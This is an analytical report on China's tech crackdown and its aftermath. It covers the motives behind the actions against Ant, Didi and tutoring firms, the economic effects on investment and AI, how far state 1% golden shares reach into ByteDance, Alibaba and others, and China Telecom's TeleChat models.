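MacroPolo counted how many of the 238 technology companies among China's 500 most valuable private businesses had received a fine, ban, restructuring order or similar reprimand in the year to October 2021. Only 3 of the 145 hardware companies (2%) had, compared with 59 of the 93 software companies (63%). One would expect that gap if Beijing wanted to favour hardware.

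But regulators focused on the largest software companies and on platforms, which connect groups of users such as buyers and sellers. MacroPolo's totals imply that they reprimanded about 73% of the platforms (roughly 55 of 75) and only 22% of the other software companies (4 of 18). The share of software companies with a reprimand was 72 percentage points higher in the top hundred of the list than in the bottom hundred. Concern about market power would give regulators a reason to spare small companies, but a plan to move talent into hardware would not, because a small games studio also employs engineers whom a chip company might want.

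For Ant, the financial explanation fits the agencies involved, their demands and, plausibly, the timing. The regulators asked for capital, licences and limits on lending, and they acted just before outside investors would have bought in. The timing could also fit the explanation that the aim was to control founders, because the regulators acted after Ma's speech. Both explanations can be true. Zhang thinks the regulators' worry was genuine and the speech helped make it political, since the regulators then took it to the top leadership.

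A grudge against Jack Ma cannot explain the rest of the campaign. Noahpinion observed in 2021 that Tencent's Pony Ma had lost even more money than Jack Ma, even though Pony Ma had been careful to flatter the leadership. If the Party had wanted to discipline rich founders as a class, it should have gone after hardware billionaires too. Asia Times pointed out that most of China's hundred richest people appeared untouched. It meant this as an objection to the idea that the campaign was about inequality, but it counts equally against the idea that the Party was targeting wealthy owners in general.

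Didi's foreign listing explains why the CAC handled the case, why it acted two days after the share sale, and why it simultaneously reviewed two other companies that had just listed in New York. Didi also dominated its market, but SAMR, the antitrust regulator, did not lead the case. An industrial policy against consumer apps would not explain the timing.

Tutoring is the hardest case for most of the explanations. The companies did not lend money, and none had a monopoly, since the Ministry of Education counted about 124,000 tutoring centres for school subjects before the order. The ban on foreign capital fits the concern about foreign shareholders, and Tech Monitor took it as a hint that Beijing might act against offshore holding structures in other industries. But that concern does not explain why officials also banned weekend classes and limited online lessons to 30 minutes. The cost and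 strain of competing for school places explain those rules much better.

Inequality therefore best explains the crackdown on tutoring, but the timing does not fit Ant, because Xi made "common prosperity" a national programme in August 2021, nine months after Ant's listing was halted. The programme may have prolonged the campaign and given officials a popular argument for it, but is unlikely to have started it.

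The most convincing account combines several motives. Different agencies had prepared their own cases, many of them over years, and got permission to act at about the same time. Industrial policy better explains which companies they left alone than which they chose. Creemers takes a similar position and identifies six distinct goals for the campaign. This account leaves open why so many agencies moved at once. MacroPolo suggests that leaders waited until the economy was strong enough to absorb the shock, and that China's recovery from the pandemic in early 2021 met that condition. Zhang points to the structure of the government.

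### Zhang's pendulum

Zhang (2021), in *Agility Over Stability*, compared Chinese regulation to "bang-bang control", an engineering term for a controller that has only two settings and jumps between them, as a simple heater does. *High Wire* develops this into what Zhang calls the dynamic pyramid model. Top leaders stand above regulators, who stand above companies, who stand above the consumers and small merchants using the platforms. The cycle runs as follows:

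1. The leaders want growth and let it be known that they support the technology industry. They lack the time and expertise to follow the details, so they leave these to regulators.
2. Regulators answer to the leaders, and an official who punishes a national champion takes a risk. Most do little. For over a decade, the Ministry of Commerce avoided reviewing mergers by companies with contractual offshore structures, whose legality was uncertain.
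3. Companies lobby to keep things that way, and censorship muffles complaints from the public. The leaders learn about problems late.
4. A crisis reaches the top, and the leaders demand action. Agencies now compete to show their zeal, and courts do little to restrain them.
5. Share prices and investment fall. That news also travels slowly, so the leaders reverse course late and abruptly.

Zhang's best example of the fourth step is the Alibaba investigation. SAMR announced it on Christmas Eve 2020 in a single sentence on its website, something it had never done before. The announcement sent Alibaba's shares down by more than 13% and cost shareholders over $100 billion, more than 35 times the $2.8 billion fine that SAMR imposed four months later. When SAMR imposed the fine, the shares rose by 7%.

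The model explains well why officials tolerated exclusive contracts for years and then punished them within months, but it is less useful for explaining why they chose tutoring companies over, say, property agents. Specialists have also objected to it. The China Story rejects the idea that the campaign was sudden, because the government had published drafts and plans since 2018. That is a fair point about the rules, but the enforcement was still sudden, since nobody reading the 2019 plan could have known that Ant's listing would fail two days before trading.

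In a review of *High Wire*, Yan (2025) doubts that "regulation" is the right word. Yan recalls Chinese internet companies that kept a room for the police, who could gain control of an office by unplugging its broadband connection, and notes that companies must now have Party branches. Yan also finds Zhang too diplomatic about Xi, whom Yan considers the campaign's mastermind. If Yan is right, Zhang attributes to the system what was partly Xi's decision. Zhang answers that such swings go back to Mao's time, though Xi's centralisation of power may have made them worse.

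For AI, the most important objection comes from Yeo's review of *High Wire* in *Pacific Affairs*. Zhang warns that today's lenient treatment of AI could lead to a crisis later. Yeo asks under what conditions this would happen, and finds that the question remains open. Without an answer, almost any history fits the model, since leniency may always end later. Yeo also doubts that China is as lenient towards AI as Zhang believes, given the CAC's strict control over online content. Zhang's own account partly supports this doubt. Platforms had much more freedom in 2015, but since 2018 the CAC has required security assessments of services that can sway public opinion, and it later wrote rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI.

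### What the campaign cost

An index of Chinese internet companies fell by 52.2% between 17 February 2021 and 15 March 2022, according to Zhao's *Regulating big tech in China*. Zhang puts Alibaba's loss of market value at over 75%. Investors were also worried about the pandemic, rising interest rates and the possible expulsion of Chinese companies from American exchanges, so regulation did not cause all of these losses.

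Event studies estimate the effect by comparing a share's movement around an announcement with the movement expected from the wider market. Zhao found that Alibaba's shares fell about 15% relative to the market when SAMR opened its investigation, and that investigations of American platforms in Europe and the United States had negligible effects when they began. Chou and Wang, in *The antitrust crackdown on big tech*, also found a substantial effect on returns in China and no statistically significant effect in the West. They attribute the difference to lengthy court reviews, which give Western companies years to resist.

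The effect on start-ups is harder to measure, because venture investment in Chinese companies reached a record $131 billion in 2021, according to Caixin's *China Venture Funding Hits Record $131 Billion Despite Crackdown* (2022). eMarketer's *China’s tech startups generated a record $131B in 2021* reports that Chinese chip companies raised $8.8 billion in venture capital, compared with $1.3 billion for their American peers. The Japan Times (2022) described investors crowding into the few industries that still seemed safe, and joking about "PPT companies" that had nothing to show but a PowerPoint presentation.

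*Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition* (Rong, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) compares 41 industries where Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Didi, Meituan or JD.com had a strong presence with 127 where they did not. The data cover 19,196 new companies and 16,984 investments from February 2020 to January 2022, split into the year before and the year after SAMR issued its antitrust guidelines for platforms on 7 February 2021. The study uses difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the 127 industries from the change in the 41 to remove anything that affected both groups equally. The investment figures exclude the six platforms' own deals.

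*When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, Rong, Sokol and colleagues' account of the final version of the study, reports that the exposed industries had 22.66% fewer monthly investments and 17.37% fewer new companies relative to the others. Early-stage funding accounted for most of the decline. The two groups had moved in parallel before the guidelines, so the later gap is less likely to be a coincidence.

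The simple averages in the 2023 version show where the investment gap came from. Exposed industries went from 3.43 investments a month to 3.08, a change too small to be statistically significant, while the others rose from 3.84 to 5.18:

(3.08 − 3.43) − (5.18 − 3.84) = −0.35 − 1.34 = −1.69

About four-fifths of the gap is growth that the exposed industries missed. Investors put their new money elsewhere more than they pulled out of these industries. The number of companies founded each month fell in both groups, by about half in the exposed industries (from 5.91 to 2.90) and by a third in the rest (from 5.84 to 3.93).

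These results probably measure the effect of the whole campaign, not just antitrust policy. The 41 industries include school tutoring, payments, financial services and ride-hailing, all of which other agencies acted against in the same months. Rong and colleagues also excluded industries that the state favoured under its Made in China 2025 manufacturing plan, so the comparison cannot measure how much money moved into chips. Still, the finding is evidence against the hope that restraining the largest companies would make room for new ones.

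Data rules had discouraged investors even before the campaign. Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou used a similar method to study the Cybersecurity Law and found that venture deals in the internet and software industries fell by more than 8% after the legislature passed it in 2016 and by more than 11% after it took effect in 2017.

Hiring suffered too. A Rhodium Group analyst wrote in DigiChina that growth in new hiring at leading ride-hailing, shopping, games and social-media companies was down 50% in December 2021 from a year earlier, while technology companies elsewhere were recruiting fast. Research spending held up better. Alibaba's accounts show product-development costs of about 57 billion yuan in the year to March 2021 and 55 billion the year after. Any damage would be slow to appear in patents, because companies file them long after they start the work.

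### Did the crackdown help or hurt AI?

The argument in favour of the crackdown is that engineers and investors who could no longer get rich from shopping apps turned to harder problems. This happened to some extent. A DigiChina contributor noted in early 2023 that Alibaba and Baidu had increased investment in AI and chip design, and Zhang credits the campaign with directing capital towards more advanced technology. But ByteDance and other platforms were also laying off staff at the end of 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared.

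The leading start-ups do not appear to have been founded by people whom the crackdown displaced. Zhipu was spun out of Tsinghua University before the crackdown began, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. MiniMax's founders came from the computer-vision company SenseTime, StepFun's had worked at Microsoft, and Moonshot's was an academic researcher. Less senior engineers may well have moved from consumer apps to model building, but no study has counted them. Even without the crackdown, ChatGPT would have drawn many of them into AI, as it did engineers in other countries.

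The campaign also weakened the companies best able to pay for AI. Tencent and Alibaba, which later became the main private backers of the independent start-ups, had both lost much of their market value. ByteDance closed its strategic investment department in January 2022, which Rong and colleagues attribute to the guidelines. Zhang told Hendrix that the crackdown had perhaps widened the gap with the United States, because American technology companies grew enormously during the AI boom while their Chinese rivals shrank. The crackdown plausibly widened the financial gap, but its effect on the quality of models is much less certain, since American controls on advanced chips began in October 2022 and would have held back Chinese developers anyway.

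Critics also blame the campaign for driving out foreign venture capital just before it was most needed. Foreign funds had paid for much of China's consumer internet, and they did retreat. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, reports that investors tied to the state supplied more than 90% of the capital committed to Chinese private equity in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021.

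The crackdown was only one cause of investors' retreat. Investment reached a record in 2021, so there was no immediate exodus. The trade war had already made private funds cautious. Chen, Gong and Li (2022) found in *Coming to the Rescue* that independent venture funds invested less in industries more exposed to the trade war, partly because they saw less chance of selling their stakes at a profit, while government funds did not pull back. Washington later imposed its own limits on American investment in Chinese AI, which President Biden ordered in August 2023 and which took effect in January 2025. Sequoia Capital had announced in June 2023 that it would separate from its Chinese arm. American funds would therefore have had trouble investing in Moonshot, StepFun and DeepSeek, which all started in 2023, even if Beijing had never acted against Ant or Didi. The crackdown probably hastened the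 retreat, and it gave foreign investors a reason to stay away that did not depend on American policy.

The dates do not support the story that Beijing's restrictions on quantitative trading, in which computer programs choose the trades, pushed Liang out of finance and into AI. This story is a more specific version of the claim that pressure from regulators produced good AI. High-Flyer, the quantitative hedge fund that is DeepSeek's parent, built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, and Liang founded DeepSeek in July 2023. China's stock exchanges did not introduce special reporting rules for program trading until that autumn. The harshest action came in February 2024, when the exchanges barred another fund, Lingjun, from trading for three days, and broader rules took effect in October 2024.

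Officials had expressed concern about quantitative trading as early as 2021, and High-Flyer apologised to its investors for poor returns that December. Liang therefore had some reasons to look beyond the stock market, but he already had the chips. The later rules are more likely to have reduced the trading profits that paid for DeepSeek than to have led to its founding.

### The turn back towards private companies

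The softer line that officials announced in 2022 and 2023 did not restore the freedom companies had before the crackdown. Caixin's *The Growing Challenges of Internet Platforms Spur Calls for Reform and Balance* (2025) described regulators again scrutinizing platforms' pricing, algorithms and treatment of workers. A month later, on 17 February 2025, Xi held a symposium in Beijing with the heads of leading private companies, the first of its kind since 2018. Jack Ma sat in the front row. Liang Wenfeng also attended, four weeks after DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous abroad.

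Xi told the audience that private business had broad prospects and that it was time for entrepreneurs to show their talents. He also called on officials to stop arbitrary fines, inspections and seizures of property. Jack Ma's presence showed that the leadership had forgiven him, but the choice of speakers still reflected its preference for hard technology. The six executives who spoke came from Huawei, the carmaker BYD, the chip designer Will Semiconductor, the robot maker Unitree, the phone and car maker Xiaomi and the farming group New Hope, and none represented an internet platform.

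The legislature passed the Private Economy Promotion Law on 30 April 2025, and it took effect on 20 May. The law gives private companies the same legal status as state-owned ones, promises them fair access to markets and finance, and encourages them to lead national research projects. It also addresses two common complaints from business owners: government bodies that don't pay their bills and police who cross provincial borders to seize assets for profit. But it requires private businesses to uphold the Party's leadership.

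The law would probably have changed little in 2021. It requires officials to consult businesses before making rules that closely affect them and to allow time for adjustment, so the tutoring companies might have used it to ask for a longer transition. But they could not have overturned the order, because many of the law's articles provide for support that companies have no means to claim, and Chinese courts do not review the Party's policy documents. The law would not have helped Didi much either, since the CAC relied on national security and kept part of its reasoning secret.

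Zhang said in 2024 that investors' pessimism came mainly from a deep mistrust of China's legal system and from doubts that companies could resist the government. The symposium did little about either, because a leader can easily withdraw his goodwill. The law could do more, but only after a company has used it to win a case against a powerful ministry.

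## ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent: what a 1% golden share controls

Between April 2020 and October 2023, while regulators were fining China's internet platforms, state investors bought 1% of a Chinese operating company at each of Weibo, ByteDance, Kuaishou, Alibaba and Tencent. A Financial Times article carried by the Irish Times described these golden shares as a way for the Party to stay involved in the companies' business after it had backed away from heavy fines. That may explain the later purchases, but the first, at Weibo, came seven months before the Shanghai exchange halted Ant's listing, and the Party had endorsed the idea of golden shares in 2013.

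ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen are two of China's leading families of AI models. How much control a 1% stake gives the state over these models depends on the rights attached to the stake and on whether the company that issued it is involved in AI.

### From state newspapers to private apps

The Chinese term for a golden share is "special management share". The Party's Central Committee used the term in its November 2013 reform programme, available in English as China Daily's *Decision of the CCCPC on Some Major Issues* (2015). Point 39 calls for experiments with such shares in "important state-owned media enterprises" after their conversion into ordinary companies. The state's stake shrinks each time a state-owned publisher sells stock to outsiders, and a share with special rights would presumably have let officials keep control of what the publisher released.

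Officials soon used the same instrument to take stakes in private companies. In 2016 the media regulator advised state-owned groups buying special management shares to ask for at least 1% of the company, a board seat and the right to review content. By October 2017 the government was pressing Tencent and Weibo to sell stakes of 1% to 2%, according to *Beijing Eyes Stake In Every Influential Chinese Media Company* (2017), a Forbes article. The shares were expected to give officials influence on the board and direct access to new technology.

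The CAC had by then given the system a legal basis in rules on online news that took effect in June 2017. In DigiChina's translation, *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017), Article 6 subjects news providers "meeting conditions" to a special management share system and leaves the CAC to write the detailed rules separately. The article does not set a percentage or mention board seats or vetoes. *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), a brief from Sayari, which sells data on corporate ownership, treats the article as an order to every online news provider, though the text covers only those "meeting conditions".

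In these rules, "news" covers reports and comments on politics, the economy, military matters, foreign affairs and sudden incidents, whether they appear on a website, a microblog, a messaging service or a livestream. Any company that offers such material to the public needs a licence from the internet regulator. This is why a system that started with newspapers was extended to short-video and social-media companies, and why the state bought into the subsidiaries that hold licences.

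### ByteDance's Beijing subsidiary

On 30 April 2021, WangTouZhongWen (Beijing) Technology became the registered owner of 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology. Neither side announced the deal, which became public in August when The Information published Osawa and Oster's *Beijing Tightens Grip on ByteDance by Quietly Taking Stake, China Board Seat*.

Three state bodies own the buyer. Bloomberg's *Beijing Tightens Grip on ByteDance With Rare China Board Seat* (2021) identifies them as the China Internet Investment Fund, which the CAC controls; China Media Group, the national broadcaster; and the investment arm of Beijing's city government. The CAC and the finance ministry set up the fund in 2016 and planned for it to manage 100 billion yuan. The fund also makes more ordinary investments, including in the AI companies SenseTime and CloudWalk. According to Chinascope, the broadcaster's mobile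 subsidiary owns 30% of the buyer, so it indirectly owns 0.3% of the ByteDance company.

The three paid 2 million yuan, or about $310,000. At that price the whole subsidiary would have been worth 200 million yuan:

2 million yuan ÷ 1% = 200 million yuan

ByteDance was the most valuable privately held technology company in the world at the time, so the state was clearly paying for a set of rights rather than 1% of the business. The profits of the Chinese operating units go to the group's offshore company, according to KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*.

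According to the Irish Times article, the subsidiary's charter let the buyer name one of three directors. It chose Wu Shugang, a Party official who had led the CAC division supervising online commentary. About a decade earlier, Wu had attracted attention with a Weibo post wishing that he could behead Chinese liberals. His experience was in propaganda, not engineering or finance, which suggests what officials wanted from the seat.

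Wu has a say in the subsidiary's business strategy, investment plans, mergers and acquisitions, and profit distribution. He also votes on the appointment and pay of its top three executives. The other two directors can outvote him on "some issues", so he may have vetoes on others that the article does not describe.

Wu, the state's director, has more power over content. The charter requires his approval before the company appoints or dismisses its editor-in-chief, the executive in charge of censorship. Under the clause quoted by the Irish Times, Wu can block an appointment or dismissal but someone else has to nominate the candidate, although the newspaper describes this as a right to appoint the chief censor. Wu can also chair a content safety committee or choose its chair, and the board has to meet whenever he proposes it. When Wu joined the board, the editor-in-chief was Zhang Fuping, who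 was also the secretary of ByteDance's Party committee, according to Sayari.

The subsidiary held some of the licences for Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and for the news app Toutiao. A person familiar with the deal told Yang and Goh (2021), in *Beijing took stake and board seat in key ByteDance domestic entity*, that the state did not get a stake in TikTok or in the Cayman Islands parent. According to Bloomberg's source, ByteDance had negotiated to keep the investment at the subsidiary level. In 2022 ByteDance renamed the subsidiary Douyin Information Service, partly to distance Wu from its products abroad.

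ByteDance says the subsidiary has "no ownership, visibility or input into ByteDance's global operations". Ownership records support the claim about ownership. However, ByteDance was responding to American worries about TikTok, and its statement does not cover what a state director can do to the company's products in China.

### Weibo, Kuaishou, Alibaba and Tencent

The other four stakes are also in mainland operating companies, and most were just as cheap. The last column of this table shows what each whole company would be worth at the price the state paid.

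| Group | Operating company | Date | Buyer | Price of 1% (yuan) | Implied value (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | Beijing Weimeng Technology | April 2020 | Vehicle of the China Internet Investment Fund | 10.7 million | 1.07 billion |
| ByteDance | Beijing ByteDance Technology | 30 April 2021 | Vehicle of the fund, the national broadcaster and the city of Beijing | 2 million | 200 million |
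| Kuaishou | Beijing Kuaishou Technology | 26 October 2022 | Beijing Radio and Television Station | 1.01 million | 101 million |
| Alibaba | Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology | 4 January 2023 | Vehicle of the China Internet Investment Fund | Not reported | n/a |
| Tencent | Shenzhen Yayue Technology | 18 October 2023 | Vehicle of the China Internet Investment Fund | 600,000 | 60 million |

Weibo, a platform similar to Twitter, gives the best official description of a golden share because it had to explain the terms to investors. Its draft prospectus for a Hong Kong listing in 2021 disclosed that the 1% shareholder of Weimeng could appoint one of three directors and had "veto rights over certain matters related to content decision, and certain future financings". The wording does not specify which decisions the veto covers. The financing veto could give the shareholder influence beyond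 censorship, because a company that needs a shareholder's consent to raise money has a reason to please that shareholder on other subjects.

The prospectus also shows why a 1% stake in such a company can be cheap. In 2020, Weibo's licensed operating companies paid $767 million in service fees to another Weibo subsidiary under contracts that transfer almost all of their economic benefit, so a shareholder entitled to 1% of what remains would earn little.

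Kuaishou is Douyin's main competitor in short video. Its new shareholder, a television station controlled by the city of Beijing, paid 1.01 million yuan, Shen reported in the *South China Morning Post*. When rumours spread that the station had a veto, Kuaishou denied that the station could block business decisions, according to Reuters' *China’s Kuaishou says state broadcaster has no veto rights over business*. It added that its subsidiary was cooperating with the station on content. The denial therefore does not rule out a veto over content, like the one at Weibo. The Standard's *State buys into Douyin Kuaishou* cited a report that the station might lack a veto but exercise control in other ways.

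At Alibaba, the CAC wanted tighter control over what appeared on Youku, a video-streaming service, and UCWeb, a web browser, according to two people involved. The subsidiary gained a director called Zhou Mo, which is also the name of a mid-level CAC official.

In October 2023, Ye found the purchase of the Tencent stake in a database of company registrations. Tencent had lobbied earlier that year for a government body from Shenzhen, its home city, to hold the share, but the buyer was a vehicle of the CAC's fund in Beijing. Executives at the video site Bilibili similarly hoped for a Shanghai shareholder. Companies probably would not have lobbied if the share were a formality. A city government has an interest in a local company's jobs and taxes, and may be easier to deal with than the national censor.

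In August 2021, investors and lawyers in China told The Information that Tencent, Alibaba and Kuaishou would probably be next to sell a stake, and all three had done so within 27 months.

### How 1% can outweigh 99%

Under China's Company Law, shareholders of a limited company normally vote in proportion to their capital. Routine decisions need more than half of the votes, and the most important ones, such as amending the charter, changing the company's capital or merging with another company, need two-thirds. An investor therefore has to own more than a third to block anything. At Weimeng, four employees of Weibo and its parent Sina own the other 99% on paper and have signed over their votes to a Weibo subsidiary, so the state's shareholder would lose an ordinary vote by 99 to 1.

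But the law lets shareholders write other rules into the company's charter (its articles of association). The charter can require the consent of a particular shareholder, or of the director that shareholder appoints, for a certain decision. The majority then cannot make that decision without the consent, even if it outvotes the small shareholder. The charter binds the company and its directors, and a shareholder can ask a court to cancel a decision that breaks it.

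Shareholders can also put a veto in a private agreement among themselves. This is easier to keep secret, but it binds only those who sign it. If one of them breaks it, the injured shareholder usually has a claim for breach of contract but may not be able to undo the decision.

Shareholders with two-thirds of the votes can delete a veto from the charter unless the veto also covers charter amendments. This would seriously worry an ordinary investor with 1%, but no Chinese internet company is likely to do it to a shareholder that belongs to its own regulator.

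The board seat works differently because each director has one vote, however much stock the appointing shareholder owns. On a board of three, the state thus gets a third of the votes for 1% of the capital. Its director needs one other director's support to win a vote, but even a director who loses every vote sees the company's plans and accounts before they become public. Shareholders need a tenth of the votes to demand an extraordinary shareholders' meeting, but a third of the directors can also demand one, so on a board of three the state's director can do it alone.

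Weibo's structure gives its state shareholder a further advantage. The contracts that let the offshore group control Weimeng allow it to buy out the four employee shareholders whenever Chinese law permits, and require them to pledge their shares as security. The state investor, Weimeng's only other owner, has not signed those contracts, so Weibo cannot force it to sell, take its shares as collateral or vote on its behalf. Weibo nevertheless maintains that it controls Weimeng, and includes the company's results in its accounts.

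A 1% stake also does not amount to state control under Chinese law. Online video rules reserve new licences for companies that the state owns or controls, and Weimeng does not qualify, even though it has had a state shareholder and director since 2020.

The Chinese golden share terms that have become public concentrate on what people read and watch. Some other governments use golden shares to protect jobs, factories and tax revenue. When the Czech-owned EP Group bought Royal Mail in April 2025, the British government secured a veto over moving Royal Mail's headquarters or tax residence. Caixin Global's *With Golden Shares, Governments Rewrite the M&A Rulebook* (2026) also describes a French board seat in a former Sanofi subsidiary, intended to keep drug manufacturing in France.

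### Doubao, Qwen and the companies behind them

ByteDance's Doubao is the most widely used chatbot in China, and the company has kept most of the models behind it proprietary, according to Fortune (2026). ByteDance also sells access to the models through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. By March 2026, the models were processing more than 120 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day, twice as many as three months earlier, according to TechNode's *Doubao surpasses 120 trillion daily tokens as usage doubles in three months* (2026).

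A ByteDance research division called Seed develops the models, and Beijing Chuntian Zhiyun Technology, a separate company from the subsidiary with the golden share, operates the Doubao app. But when the CAC cleared the first Chinese chatbots for public release in August 2023, Chinese news reports listed ByteDance's model, then called Skylark, under Douyin. The subsidiary with the golden share may therefore have been the model's registered provider, at least at first. If so, Wu's committee could plausibly claim authority over Doubao's answers. Because Seed is a division and not a company, outsiders cannot easily tell which subsidiary employs the researchers or owns the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves.

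The separation is clearer at Alibaba, where the state's share is in Guangzhou Lujiao, on the video and browser side of the group, while the cloud division develops Qwen. The March 2025 user agreement for Alibaba's Tongyi app, which ran on Qwen models, was with another company, Shanghai Zhixin Puhui Technology. The products may overlap somewhat, because Quark, an AI assistant based on Qwen, grew out of the browser business. The known terms give the state's director no role in developing the model itself.

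ByteDance's charter is the only one of the five whose terms are public in any detail. Applied to the decisions that an AI developer has to make, they look like this:

| Decision | Known right of the state's director at ByteDance's subsidiary |
|---|---|
| Who runs content control | Must approve the appointment or dismissal of the editor-in-chief |
| Content safety policy | Chairs the committee or chooses its chair |
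| Computing budget | A vote on investment plans, if the subsidiary is the one paying |
| Senior management | A vote on the top three executives and their pay |
| Hiring of researchers | None |
| Research topics and training methods | None, beyond a vote on the subsidiary's general strategy |
| Publishing or withholding weights | None |

The stake thus gives officials the most control over a chatbot's outputs, where they need it least. China's 2023 rules on generative AI already require every provider to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent its models from producing content that incites subversion or endangers national security. Even a start-up with no state investors must follow these rules and register its model with the CAC before offering it to the public. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes control over information as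 a core design requirement of the system.

Control over a chatbot's outputs can extend somewhat into research. No one approves each answer before it is sent, as an editor can with a newspaper article, so the developer has to influence the answers in advance by filtering the training data, rewarding the model for acceptable replies and blocking certain questions. A content safety committee could reasonably ask for a say in all three, and might delay a model that failed its tests. Its involvement would mostly affect the last stages of training. It would have no obvious reason to interfere with the size of the model, the number of chips used to train it or the choice of researchers.

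How much a shareholder can control also depends on whether the company releases its models. ByteDance keeps most of its models to itself, so whoever controls its services controls nearly every use of those models. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models, and developers from Southeast Asia to the Middle East have built on them. Fortune reports that Meta used Qwen in training its Muse Spark model. Neither Alibaba nor a shareholder can recall those copies or change their output. A state director who wanted to keep control of a model would have to stop its release, and no published right allows that.

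The stakes in ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent differ from the national AI fund's vote in DeepSeek because DeepSeek's main business is developing models. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes DeepSeek as partially state-owned.

### How much power the shares add

The boldest claim of strong control is the title of a Sayari product page, *1% ownership stake. 100% veto power*. The page claims that golden shares give the state dominion over content algorithms and strategic decisions at Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Sayari sells data to organisations looking for hidden links to the Chinese state, so it benefits commercially if those links matter. Its longer brief is more careful and acknowledges that the director's role varies by case.

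The ByteDance charter is much stronger evidence that the golden share gives the state control over content than that it gives control over strategy, where Wu is one of three directors. For Alibaba and Tencent, the evidence is a shareholder's name, a percentage and, in Alibaba's case, a new director. It is reasonable to suspect that their terms resemble ByteDance's, but a registered 1% stake does not prove that a veto exists.

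Sayari also repeats media reports that the CAC bought into ByteDance because the Trump administration was trying to force a sale of TikTok's American business, and that the purchase secured control of TikTok's algorithm. The timing is plausible, since the attempt began in 2020. But the state's director sits in a subsidiary that has no stake in TikTok. In August 2020, Beijing had also added recommendation algorithms like TikTok's to the list of technologies that companies need a licence to export, which let officials veto the sale without owning any shares.

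Paul Haswell, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, told Yang and Goh that such stakes were turning technology companies into "SOE-lite" entities. The comparison does not fit the known terms well, since the state appoints an SOE's leaders, while Wu has one vote on the leaders of a single subsidiary. American officials tend to go further, and the House Homeland Security Committee holds that Chinese developers increasingly answer to Beijing. That may be correct, but golden shares are weak evidence for it, since companies without one must obey the same regulators.

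Jeffrey Towson, a former Peking University professor, told Nikkei Asia that 1% of ByteDance "doesn't change much", because the state can control Chinese media without owning it. ByteDance's history supports this. In April 2018, three years before the state bought its share, the broadcasting regulator ordered the company to shut down Neihan Duanzi, a popular app for jokes and videos. ByteDance closed it permanently, and its founder Zhang Yiming published an apology.

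The 2017 news rules already let the CAC inspect a provider, order changes and temporarily stop it from updating its news. Fines cannot exceed 30,000 yuan, which is trivial for a large platform, but licences last only three years and the CAC can refuse to renew them. Providers must also have an editor-in-chief and report the appointment to the internet authorities. ByteDance's charter adds a right to approve the appointment before the company makes it, and gives an official a regular place in the discussions.

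The authorities fined Weibo for inappropriate posts after a state fund had obtained a veto over some of its content decisions and the right to a board seat, which suggests that a golden share does not make a regulator's other powers unnecessary. Either the fund's director had not managed to prevent the posts, or the regulator preferred a public penalty. Weibo's prospectus dates the state's purchase to April 2020. Datenna's *China’s crackdown on Big Tech* mistakenly places it last, after new content rules in 2021 and then the fine.

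The share does not seem to protect a company from regulators either. Feng Chucheng, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum, told Bloomberg that a state-backed investor would not clear the way for ByteDance to go public, because officials were worried about how much data the company held.

On the known terms, golden shares give officials little control over research, chips or model weights, so the sceptics are mostly right about AI. The shares do give officials more information, some control over the choice of censors and a chance to intervene quietly before a company makes a decision. These powers are useful to a regulator that wants to avoid public confrontations, and Tencent's attempt to choose its shareholder suggests that companies take the shares seriously.

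No public record shows a state shareholder using a veto at any of the five companies. Weibo disclosed that its state shareholder has a veto, and ByteDance's charter includes one over the choice of editor-in-chief, but neither document describes a blocked decision. This is only weak evidence that the vetoes have gone unused. A blocked financing at Weibo would probably have become known, because listed companies have to tell investors about serious setbacks, but the rejection of an editor at an unlisted subsidiary would not. A board that knows whom Wu would refuse also has little reason to nominate that person.

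## China Telecom and China Mobile: can state-owned enterprises train frontier models?

The state fully controls China Telecom and China Mobile, whereas a golden share gives officials only one director and a few vetoes in a subsidiary. Their parent groups, which SASAC supervises, own about 64% and 69% of the two listed companies, and the Party chooses their chairmen. Both companies earn steady profits and have far larger investment budgets than the start-ups that lead Chinese AI. If state ownership and money were enough to produce a frontier model, these two companies should have one.

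Published tests give no sign that China Telecom or China Mobile trains frontier models. China Telecom has trained very large models on Chinese chips. On one Chinese benchmark, its newest release scores about as well as the lighter models of DeepSeek and Zhipu. No published result shows it matching those companies' best models, let alone Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

### TeleChat from 2024 to 2025

China Telecom's Institute of Artificial Intelligence (TeleAI) develops the TeleChat language models. In September 2024 it announced that it had trained two of them on tens of thousands of Chinese chips. Jiang reported in *China Telecom say AI model with 1 trillion parameters* that one was TeleChat2-115B, an open model with 115 billion parameters, and the other was an unnamed model with a trillion parameters. The company did not say which chips it had used for the larger model, though it had a partnership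 with Huawei.

The later models built on TeleChat2 are better evidence of ability than a parameter count. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (July 2025) gives the training data as 10 trillion tokens and reports that T1-115B, a version trained to reason at length, outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini, which had been released 14 and 10 months earlier. OpenAI's o3 had by then been available for three months and Moonshot was releasing Kimi K2, so a developer close to the frontier would have compared its model with newer rivals.

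TeleChat3 followed in December 2025, and its largest models are mixtures of experts. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The model can therefore have a very large number of parameters but use only a small share of them for each token.

The flagship, TeleChat3-105B-A4.7B-Thinking, has 105 billion parameters and uses 4.7 billion of them per token. For each token, a router selects four of 192 experts, and one additional expert processes every token. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also describes models with 438 billion and 1.119 trillion parameters. The largest was trained on 8,192 chips.

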